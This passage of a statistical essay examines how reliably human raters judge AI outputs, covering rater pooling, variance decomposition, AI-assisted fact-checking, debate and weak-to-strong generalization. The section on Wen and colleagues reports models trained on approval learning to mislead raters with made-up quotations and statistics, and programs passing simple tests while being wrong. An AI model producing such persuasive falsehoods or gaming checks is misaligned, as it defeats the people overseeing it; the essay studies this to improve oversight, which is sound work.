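reliability = m × r ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

In *PainterBench* (2026), one creativity rating of a drawing has a reliability of 0.39, and the average of eight has 0.84. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), averaging two ratings of each AI or human consultation raised the ICC from 0.57 to 0.73. Reliability approaches 1 as the panel grows, but the pooled d' levels off at its limit. A hundred raters who share a bias will give nearly the same averages as another hundred with that bias.

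Asking one rater more questions can add less information than expected, for a similar reason. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers rated 200 conversations between people about films on 18 qualities. Averaging about five workers' accuracy ratings raised their reliability from 0.30 to 0.69. But ratings of satisfaction, trust, accuracy and many other qualities largely rose and fell together, as if each rater had formed one overall impression and repeated it.

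The pooling formula assumes that raters are equally skilled. When they aren't, a simple average can be less accurate than the best rater alone. For example, if one rater has a d' of 2 and four have a d' of 0.5, all with independent errors, averaging their scaled ratings gives a d' of only 1.8. *Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds* (2011) describes the best rule for independent normal evidence, which gives more weight to more precise observers. With that rule, the same five raters reach a d' of 2.2. A majority vote also loses accuracy because it ignores how confident each rater is. Five independent raters with a d' of 1 are right 83% of the time by majority vote and 87% of the time if their ratings are averaged.

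To estimate c, an experimenter needs ground truth and has to correlate the ratings separately within each class. If the classes are combined, accurate raters' ratings correlate simply because the raters are accurate. The data must also record who gave each rating, and Pandita and colleagues note that public datasets often omit this.

### Dividing the variance among items and raters

Generalizability theory, a branch of statistics from educational testing, splits the variance in ratings into parts due to items, raters, their combinations and a remainder. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) applied it to their own benchmark in *Two Emojis of Difference*. Eight language models had summarised sentences as emojis, and three Bangla speakers each rated all eight summaries for 290 of the sentences on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings.

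| Source of variance | Share | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | 29.1% | Generosity: the three averages were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35 |
| Sentence | 7.3% | Some sentences got better ratings from everyone |
| Sentence × rater | 22.9% | Raters differed over which sentences had good emojis |
| Remainder | 32.6% | Inconsistency and anything unexplained |

Most of the missing 8% is variance that arises because raters or sentences favoured particular models.

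The benchmark was meant to find the best model. A generous rater raises every model's average equally, so generosity doesn't affect the ranking, but a rater's liking for a particular model does. The error variance in a model's average is

(model × rater) ÷ raters + (model × sentence) ÷ sentences + remainder ÷ (raters × sentences)

From the published figures, the model × rater variance is about 0.068 and the remaining variance 0.64. With three raters and 290 sentences, the model × rater term adds 0.023 to the variance of a model's average score, and the remainder adds only 0.0007. The standard error of that average is about 0.15 points, while the best and worst models were 0.34 points apart. More sentences would barely reduce the error, because the model × rater term shrinks only with more raters.

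The conventional analysis, which does not account for the raters being a sample, found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated raters as the sample, they found no significant differences. Claude 3 Haiku ranked first when they left out one rater and last when they left out another.

A reliability of 0.8 would take an estimated 27 raters, and even that may be too few. The raters disagreed about the models more than the models differed, so the standard estimate of the true variance between models is below zero. If the models were equally good, no panel of any size could rank them reliably.

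This method treats shared bias as signal. In Kishore's simulation, differences between the learners' requests accounted for 67.5% of the variance in AI scores, and part of that was the built-in preference for length. Among the Bangla raters, by contrast, one extra emoji added 0.33 points to one rater's score, 0.09 to another's and nothing detectable to the third's. If all three had liked extra emojis equally, the benchmark would have looked more reliable.

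The estimates also depend on which components the model includes. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench to the physician, 15.8% to the medical criterion and 81.8% to a remainder, which they interpret as noise. But their model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder includes real differences between answers on which the physicians agreed. Their disagreement rate can be used to split the remainder roughly, with about 23% of the total variance due to the case and about 58% due to disagreement that the physicians' general strictness doesn't explain.

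### Error, values or answers made up on the spot

Researchers dispute what such disagreement means. The traditional view is that raters are trying to report the same thing but make errors, which averaging reduces. HealthBench provides some support for this view. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases in which the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases without such problems. They split on 13.4% of cases in which the medicine itself was uncertain, a figure that should have been higher if differing medical philosophies drove the disagreement.

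The effect is real but small, explaining about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged a case twice, so nobody knows how much of the rest comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. It could be a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

If disagreement between raters is error, efficiency keeps its usual meaning, and pooling their ratings raises it. Missing context is a special case because it also limits the ideal observer, so supplying the context could greatly improve accuracy without changing the raters' efficiency.

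Others think averaging can erase legitimate differences between raters. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to mental health problems. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was between 0.087 and 0.295, and was worst on suicide and self-harm. The psychiatrists differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another stressed keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised culture. Because only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, the study can't show whether the differences came from professional philosophy or personal habit.

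Stable differences between people also appear in larger groups. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people rated emotional scenarios, and their departures from the average rating on one half of the items correlated at 0.659 with their departures on the other half. Allowing for how each person used the scale didn't weaken the correlation. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, analysed 553 people's ratings of artworks. On the scale from abstract to figurative art, 28% of them leaned the opposite way from the group, and 20 ratings from a person were enough to improve predictions of that person's other ratings. Because such differences are predictable, and so not pure noise, a prediction limit based on agreement between people can be lower than one based on one person's repeated judgments. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) used the first kind of limit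 in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*.

Some of the evidence for plural values is weaker than it looks. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians which of three chatbot answers to each locally sensitive question were acceptable. Three people judged each question. For 79% of the 107 questions, a majority accepted more than one answer, and Chua and colleagues interpret this as a sign that several cultural perspectives are valid. But people accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, a majority would have accepted more than one answer for about 80% of the questions. The participants' written reasons are better evidence than the percentage.

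If raters disagree because their values differ, each needs a separate ideal observer, just as when the target is a rater's own considered choice. The average of the three psychiatrists' ratings would be a poor target because it may be a compromise that none of them would endorse.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that both camps assume too much, because raters may have no preference until someone asks for one. They looked at two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user typed "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help, as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave instructions for disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

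Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent repeat ratings and judged that 57% reflected no real preference. Because they had selected these ratings for inconsistency, the percentage doesn't show how common such answers are overall. A more telling result is that 16.7% of paired harm ratings differed by over 30 points when the two prompts meant the same thing. The researchers doubt that inattention explains this, because people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent.

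Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters judged prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may simply have selected severe raters.

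When people have no preference, efficiency is undefined because they have no considered choice for a quick judgment to match. Averaging their answers would then precisely estimate how they respond to a particular wording. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating a small subset of items, sometimes in different words, and excluding or giving less weight to answers that vary without good reason.

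Repeated ratings can separate stable differences from passing ones, but a stable difference isn't necessarily legitimate. One rater may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "comforting", and clearer instructions would remove that disagreement. People in Clark and colleagues' experiment disagreed about what spelling mistakes meant, and they may have held their beliefs firmly, but the question of who wrote the passage had one correct answer.

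## How well people judge answers from capable models, with and without AI help

Whether a program works is a matter of fact, but a rater may lack the time or knowledge to check. AI companies nevertheless train models on raters' approval, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so a model could learn to win approval without getting more answers right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this possibility in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

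### Raters before and after training on approval

The first task used passages of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), each with a question and two possible answers. A small language model chose an answer and argued for it. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read it all. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write and run their own tests.

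Wen and colleagues compared the models' outputs before and after training on an automatic stand-in for human approval. For the reading questions, they tried two stand-ins, one built from people's verdicts on similar arguments and one from Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, any program that passed the two simplest tests counted as approved. The last column below converts the error rates to d', assuming raters had no bias toward either verdict.

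| Task and source of approval | Raters' errors | Wrong outputs accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 0.36 → −0.43 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 0.47 → 0.09 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 0.97 → 0.22 |

The models hardly became more accurate, so the raters' extra approval was mostly a mistake. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Before training, the model's answers sometimes began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other, which made its mistakes easier to notice. After training, its arguments were consistent and included more convincing made-up quotations and statistics.

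In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind the experiment. The software had cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models that stood in for human approval received no passages. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with Chatbot Arena votes, the resulting model answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, A or B.

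Chandna and colleagues repeated that training with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which received the full passages and reasoned in writing before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer gained approval at the expense of accuracy. The original team regarded the missing information as a realistic feature of hurried human evaluation, though their paper doesn't mention it. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so the error rates in the table still show how badly people can judge persuasive outputs, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training produces such outputs.

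### When raters read the evidence backwards

In the first row of the table, raters went from being right slightly more than half the time to being wrong 58.5% of the time. About half of the model's answers were correct, so the raters must have accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which makes d' negative.

Squaring d' removes its sign, as it did for GPT-4 as a judge of authorship. If the ideal observer's d' is 3, the raters' efficiency was 1.4% before training and 2.0% after. By that measure they improved by more than 40%, even though their verdicts had gone from slightly useful to slightly harmful.

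The simplest remedy is to keep the sign and report the second figure as −2.0%. The verdicts carry as much information as an ideal observer could get from 2.0% of the evidence, but only for someone who knows to reverse them. Knowing this requires ground truth, and the reversal could stop working as soon as the model or the raters changed.

The sign of d' also matters when averaging across raters. If one rater has a d' of 1 and another has a d' of −1, each has an unsigned efficiency of 11% against the same ideal observer, so their average efficiency is also 11%. But if their errors are independent, averaging their ratings gives a d' of zero.

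A badly placed criterion can push a rater's accuracy below 50% even when d' is positive. Suppose only 10% of answers are right, and a rater accepts 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The rater's accuracy is 44%, but d' is 0.59. An experimenter therefore needs the hit and false-alarm rates, or at least the share of correct answers, before concluding that raters accept wrong answers more often than right ones.

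Sampling error can also produce a negative d'. If Wen and colleagues collected one verdict on each of their 250 questions, the error rate of 58.5% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 65%. The true interval is somewhat wider because they had to reweight the questions, so the raters may have been only slightly worse than chance.

### Two simple tests as a constrained ideal observer

The programming task shows how a constrained ideal observer, limited to the evidence raters had, can help explain their mistakes. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues found that the rule "approve the program if it passes the two simplest tests" correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59. By comparison, two raters' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, and a rater's verdict correlated with whether the program was actually correct at only 0.49.

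The rule was therefore nearly as good as a second rater at predicting a rater's verdict. If each verdict consists of a part that raters share and independent noise, a perfect predictor of the shared part would correlate with one rater at √0.63, or 0.79. On that assumption, the rule accounts for (0.59 ÷ 0.79)², or about 55%, of the variance in the shared part. Some of the rest probably came from reading the code, since raters often looked for lines that would crash on unusual inputs.

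Training a model can make even an ideal observer less accurate, as an invented example shows. Half of the model's programs are wrong, every correct program passes two simple tests, and 70% of the wrong ones fail at least one. An ideal observer who sees only the test results judges 85% of the programs correctly. If the model then learns to pass simple tests, so that only 30% of its wrong programs fail at least one, the observer's accuracy falls to 65%. The observer still makes the best possible use of the results, but they now contain less evidence.

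One of the trained model's wrong programs passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The benchmark has an average of 34 tests per problem, and an ideal observer with all of them would never err, because the experiment defines a correct program as one that passes them. Raters who rely on a few simple tests would gain more from better tests than from lessons in interpreting the results.

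### When to overrule a model that is usually right

A rater often knows a model is right most of the time and has to spot the exceptions. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone and then questioned GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, for as long as they liked. They knew the model was usually right, and its initial answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

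People answered 55% of the questions correctly on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting all of the model's initial answers. They correctly answered 72 (about 38%) of the 192 questions that the model initially got wrong, and their overall score implies that they correctly answered about 82% of the rest. If we treat agreeing with the model as judging it to be right, these rates give a d' of 0.60 for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

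An evaluator with a d' of 0.60 can do little better than accept every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time. The table gives the best possible accuracy for different values of d', assuming a perfectly placed criterion and the usual normal distributions.

| d' for telling right answers from wrong ones | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 75.3% |
| 1 | 78% |
| 1.5 | 82% |
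| 2 | 87% |

At a d' of 0.6, the best policy is to accept about 98% of the right answers and 94% of the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues' participants rejected 18% of the right answers, far more than the 2% or so that is best at their level of skill. Their stricter criterion could still be sensible if missing an error is much worse than rejecting a right answer.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but the difference in overall accuracy (73% against 69%) wasn't significant. In a second study, people researched a stronger model's answers online and became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones.

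An earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, since people with a chatbot outperformed both unaided people and the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when they talked to the model for more than one turn. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy works while people know things that the model doesn't, so it should help less as models improve.

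Researchers can also measure this skill by planting errors, because they then know which answers are wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d' of 1.13 and a strict criterion. With the same d' and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but objected to about 29% of the correct ratings. They also seldom acted on what they noticed, revising their own ratings 21% of the time when the AI was wrong and 17% of the time when it was right.

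### Fact-checking with more or less help

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of an AI's output help a rater. Raters checked the accuracy of sentences from Google Gemini's answers and could search the web. An AI fact-checker checked all 1,918 sentences and was right 87.7% of the time, compared with an average of 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for their majority votes.

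The AI judged each sentence many times, and the share of matching verdicts served as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where that confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave separate groups different kinds of help with the low-confidence sentences. Some saw only the AI's search results, or the results together with quotations it had selected. Others also saw its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. Only the group that saw just the search results and quotations was significantly more accurate than unaided individuals, at 73.3% compared with 69.3%. Assuming raters favored neither answer, this raised d' from 1.01 to 1.24, so a single rater's verdict carried about 50% more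 information. Since all the raters could search the web, the quotations may have helped mainly by saving them time.

When raters saw the quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and didn't fall on those it had misjudged (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% on the first group but significantly lowered it on the second, so the overall benefit disappeared.

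Jain and colleagues reached 91.3% overall by combining the AI with a larger group of raters who saw the quotations. Some of the gain over 89.3% may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a final round with more experienced raters, combining the AI with raters who had no help reached 90.3%. In that round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

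### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed another form of help called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that assigning the answer can make consultancy look artificially weak, because the consultant may have to defend an answer it wouldn't choose.

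Early results with human judges depended on who could see the evidence. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They report that short debates without full access to the information didn't help people answer hard reading questions. But debate beat consultancy when the debaters had a passage that the judge couldn't see. A debater who quotes a hidden passage gives the judge new evidence, which also raises the ideal observer's d'. If the judge can already read the whole passage, a debate can help only by pointing out evidence that the judge would otherwise miss or misuse.

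Carro and colleagues tested debates about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. In the debate group, d' rose from about −0.31 to 0.27. Their unsigned efficiency would have fallen even though they had clearly improved, because it ignores the sign of d' and 0.27 is smaller than 0.31.

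Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 judges, which are small enough that the final gap of 9 percentage points could easily be random variation. The debate group also had more room to improve because it happened to start lower, and its final accuracy of 57.6% wasn't clearly better than guessing.

Carro and colleagues got higher scores by grouping the judges' answers and weighting each vote by the judge's confidence. With this voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. This was a reanalysis of the same people's answers, so it doesn't independently confirm that debate works. Accuracy did not improve when judges discussed a debate with each other, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

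*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a smaller improvement for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9 percentage points to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, however, showing raters a case for each verdict made no difference, whether or not the AI's verdict was right. Those raters could look up the facts themselves, so a debate could add less evidence.

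### Why two sources can beat one

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deception, judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe and checking facts. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time by plurality vote, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. They often erred on different items:

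| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew which source to trust would score 78.0%, because both sources were wrong on the other 22.0% of items. The researchers excluded datasets on which an AI scored 70% or more, including several safety tests on which it was right over 95% of the time, so the similar scores of people and AI don't mean that they are equally good at such tasks in general.

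Two sources together can be more accurate than either one alone if each is better on a recognisable kind of question. Suppose people are right on 90% of questions about manners and 50% of questions about code, while an AI is right on 50% of those about manners and 90% of those about code. With equal numbers of each, both average 70%, but sending every question to the better source gives 90%.

They can also do so by contributing different evidence about the same item. Let d₁ be the AI's sensitivity, d₂ the people's, and c the correlation between their evidence among items of the same class. We can predict part of the people's evidence from the AI's. What remains separates the classes by d₂ − c × d₁ and has a variance of 1 − c². It is uncorrelated with the AI's evidence, so the squares add:

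combined d'² = d₁² + (d₂ − c × d₁)² ÷ (1 − c²)

The second term measures how much people's judgments add when an organisation already has the AI's verdict. It can be zero even when people do better than chance. For example, a person with a d' of 0.6 adds nothing if the AI's d' is 2 and c is 0.3.

We can apply this roughly to the results of Shi and colleagues by treating every item as a choice between two equally common answers. The accuracies then correspond to d' values of 0.79 for the AI and 0.64 for the committees, and we estimate from the table that c is about 0.58. The combined d' is only 0.82, which corresponds to 66% accuracy. With independent evidence, accuracy would be 69%.

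Both are far below 78.0% because that figure includes lucky guesses. If two people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each is right half the time, and someone who always knew which one to trust would score 75%. But coin tosses provide no evidence about the answers, so no method of combining them could beat 50%. Lucky guesses are less common when there are many possible answers, as in some of Shi and colleagues' tasks, and the calculation also ignores any recognisable differences between kinds of item. The achievable figure is therefore probably higher than 66%, though still well below 78.0%.

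### Why simple routing gained so little

A router chooses either the person's answer or the AI's for each item, usually by comparing their confidence. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing averaged 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the better of the two sources.

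Choosing between the two sources matters only when they disagree, which they did on 28.2% of the items. The AI was right in 55% of those disagreements, so a router is worth using only if it picks the right source more than 55% of the time. A router that picked correctly in 65% of disagreements would raise overall accuracy from 65.3% to 68.1%.

Confidence was a poor guide to who was right. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.64 for agreement within the human committee. Rescaling the scores can make answers given 80% confidence right 80% of the time, but it doesn't necessarily help to tell which answers are right. A language model that read each question and decided who should answer it did no better, although its instructions described the kinds of question people had answered well in an earlier study.

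The earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a gain of only 0.4 percentage points from routing (68.9% to 69.3%). The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Routing worked for Jain and colleagues because their fact-checker's confidence identified sentences on which people were clearly better.

### Help that adds evidence and help that replaces judgment

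Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of AI help. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with smaller questions. But on items that the AI got wrong when it worked alone, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with smaller questions.

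Copying the AI would have this effect. Suppose raters with help copy the AI on a share w of the items and judge the rest as they would without help. On items the AI gets wrong, their accuracy is multiplied by 1 − w, so the two falls imply w values of 44% and 40%. Treating each committee as one rater, we can then calculate how accurate the same amount of copying would make them on items the AI gets right.

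| Kind of help | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy when the AI was right | Copying alone predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 36.7% → 20.6% | 76% → 84% | 87% |
| Smaller questions | 36.2% → 21.8% | 78% → 89% | 87% |

Copying accounts for most of the change in both cases. By contrast, the quotations in the fact-checking experiment improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong, as we would expect if raters used them as evidence.

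Raters often had the information they needed to disagree with Sonnet. On a test of lie detection, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time. The second kind of help left raters little to do on some tasks. For questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers.

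These comparisons aren't conclusive, because Shi and colleagues collected the data in separate studies and could not show that they had assigned people to the studies at random. The assistants also couldn't search the web, while the models working alone could on two of the datasets. On one of those, a test of factual questions, candidate answers lowered people's accuracy by 26 percentage points, so some of the harm may have come from bad advice.

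A greater willingness to answer "safe" could also explain the results for unsafe plans. Raters recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with smaller questions, but they got better at recognising safe plans. Checking this explanation would require d' for each condition.

Copying an AI can raise a rater's d' and efficiency while making the rater less useful. A person with a d' of 0.6 who starts copying an AI with a d' of 2 will look much more efficient, but will add nothing for anyone who already has the AI's answers. In Shi and colleagues' data, knowing whether to trust the person or Sonnet would have given 78.0% accuracy when people worked unaided, but only about 72% after they had seen Sonnet's candidate answers. Asking raters for a verdict before showing them any advice would preserve their independent judgment. Comparing that verdict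 with their final one would show how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

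## What a stronger model learns from imperfect judgments

AI companies train models on raters' verdicts, and these models may become more accurate than the raters or may copy their mistakes. Raters' efficiency describes only how good the verdicts are, but what a model learns also depends on the kinds of mistakes in them.

### An experiment with models in place of people

The standard experiment comes from OpenAI, where Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether people could train models more capable than themselves. They used small language models in place of the people:

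1. They trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new items. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

Because the supervisors were models, the results apply to people only as far as people make similar kinds of mistakes.

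Burns and colleagues scored each student by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is how far it got from the supervisor's accuracy towards the ceiling:

PGR = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, in a side experiment on recognising images, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 network that was right 56.6% of the time. A newer image model scored 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's, so its PGR was 7.6 ÷ 18.3, or 41.5%. A smaller student scored 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was higher, at 57.8%, because it scored only 63.7% when trained on correct ones.

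The main experiments used language models related to GPT-4, the largest of which had about ten million times the training compute of the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
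| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps in size | Training a chain of models, each somewhat larger than the last |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training the student on the text of the answers first |

On the language tasks, rewarding confidence raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor. The student could then depart from labels that conflicted with what it had already learned.

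The last task, reward modelling, is the closest to what AI companies do with raters' verdicts. A company trains a reward model to predict people's preferences, then uses it to train the chatbot. First training on the text of the answers added 10 to 20 percentage points to PGR, and stopping the training at the best moment raised it to 30–40%. But finding that moment required the correct labels, which someone supervising a more capable model would not have.

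The "correct" labels for reward modelling were people's preferences, which surely contained some noise. But random errors in the test labels can't explain the low PGR, because they shrink the differences between the supervisor, the student and the ceiling by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

### Why efficiency and PGR can differ

Efficiency measures how much evidence a supervisor extracts, while PGR measures how much of its own potential a student recovers. The hypothetical wavering and narrow raters show why neither number determines the other. Both have an efficiency of 40%, but the wavering rater uses eight of the ten cues inconsistently, while the narrow rater uses only five of them but does so more consistently.

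Suppose each rater labels a very large number of essays, and a student that can use all ten cues learns from the labels by regression. Like an equation fitted to the rater's judgments, the student learns the rater's cue weights but not the noise, so its efficiency is r² under the formula that separates noise from wrong weights. Its accuracy cannot exceed the ideal observer's, which is 78.5%.

| | Wavering rater | Narrow rater |
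|---|---|---|
| Rater's efficiency | 40% | 40% |
| Rater's accuracy | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Student's efficiency | 80% | 50% |
| Student's accuracy | 76.0% | 71.2% |
| PGR | 73% | 22% |

Raters with very different efficiencies can also produce the same PGR. If a rater's weights are ideal, the student reaches the ceiling given enough labels, however noisy the rater is. PGR would be 100% whether the rater's efficiency was 50% (*a* = 1) or 20% (*a* = 2).

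The two measures also use different scales. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time, a student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, PGR is 50%. On the usual assumptions, their d' values are 0.51, 1.35 and 2.56, so the student uses only 28% as much evidence as the ceiling model.

### Random errors and patterned errors

Burns and colleagues tested whether the kind of label error matters. They took correct labels and changed enough of them to match a weak model's accuracy. They changed labels at random in some sets, on the longest or shortest texts in others, and on the items hardest or easiest for the strong model in others. The sets were equally accurate, but the students' results varied greatly. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors were on the longest texts, students quickly learned to make the same errors.

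A student can overcome random errors in its training labels because most of the labels on similar items are usually correct. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, and the training data contain 25 essays that look alike to the student and have the same true source. The chance that most of their labels are wrong is about 0.3%. But if a supervisor labels every formal essay as AI-written, all 25 labels on a group of formal human essays will be wrong, and a larger group would only reinforce the mistake.

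In another experiment, on science questions, Burns and colleagues built supervisors that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce their judgments exactly. The students barely outperformed these supervisors. Students trained on labels with random errors at the same rate became much more accurate than their labels. Burns and colleagues then added random errors to the labels of one of the reproducible supervisors. The student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, as the formula predicts for a rater with both noise and wrong weights.

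They also made the supervisor trivial to imitate by writing its verdict into each question. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% when they rewarded confidence.

The mistakes of real weak models fell between these extremes. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones did.

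Strong models may copy human mistakes more easily than they copy the mistakes of small models. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because they learn from human writing. The strong models in their experiments had no such practice at predicting small models. Jakesch and colleagues trained classifiers that learned which AI-written profiles people would mistake for human ones, so at least some human errors are regular enough for a model to learn.

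When many raters share the labelling, one rater's unusual cue weights act much like noise, and the student can average them out. Mistakes that most raters share remain, as they do when ratings are pooled. Training on approval can make these mistakes worse, because the model may learn to produce outputs that exploit them. Wen and colleagues saw approval of wrong answers rise much less when they rewarded a model for correctness instead of approval.

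### When disagreeing with the supervisor is an improvement

Under some conditions, we can calculate the student's minimum gain without knowing the correct answers. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves this for tasks with numerical answers, where error is the average squared distance from the truth.

Imagine every possible set of predictions as a point in space. The sets that the student can learn form a region, and training moves the student to the point in it that is closest to the supervisor. Suppose the truth also lies in the region, and the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The student could then move along a line towards the truth, but this can't bring it closer to the supervisor, because it is already at the closest point. The angle at the student, between the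 supervisor and the truth, must therefore be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem,

supervisor's error ≥ student's error + misfit

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6. We can measure the misfit on unlabelled items, so the guaranteed gain of 4 requires no ground truth.

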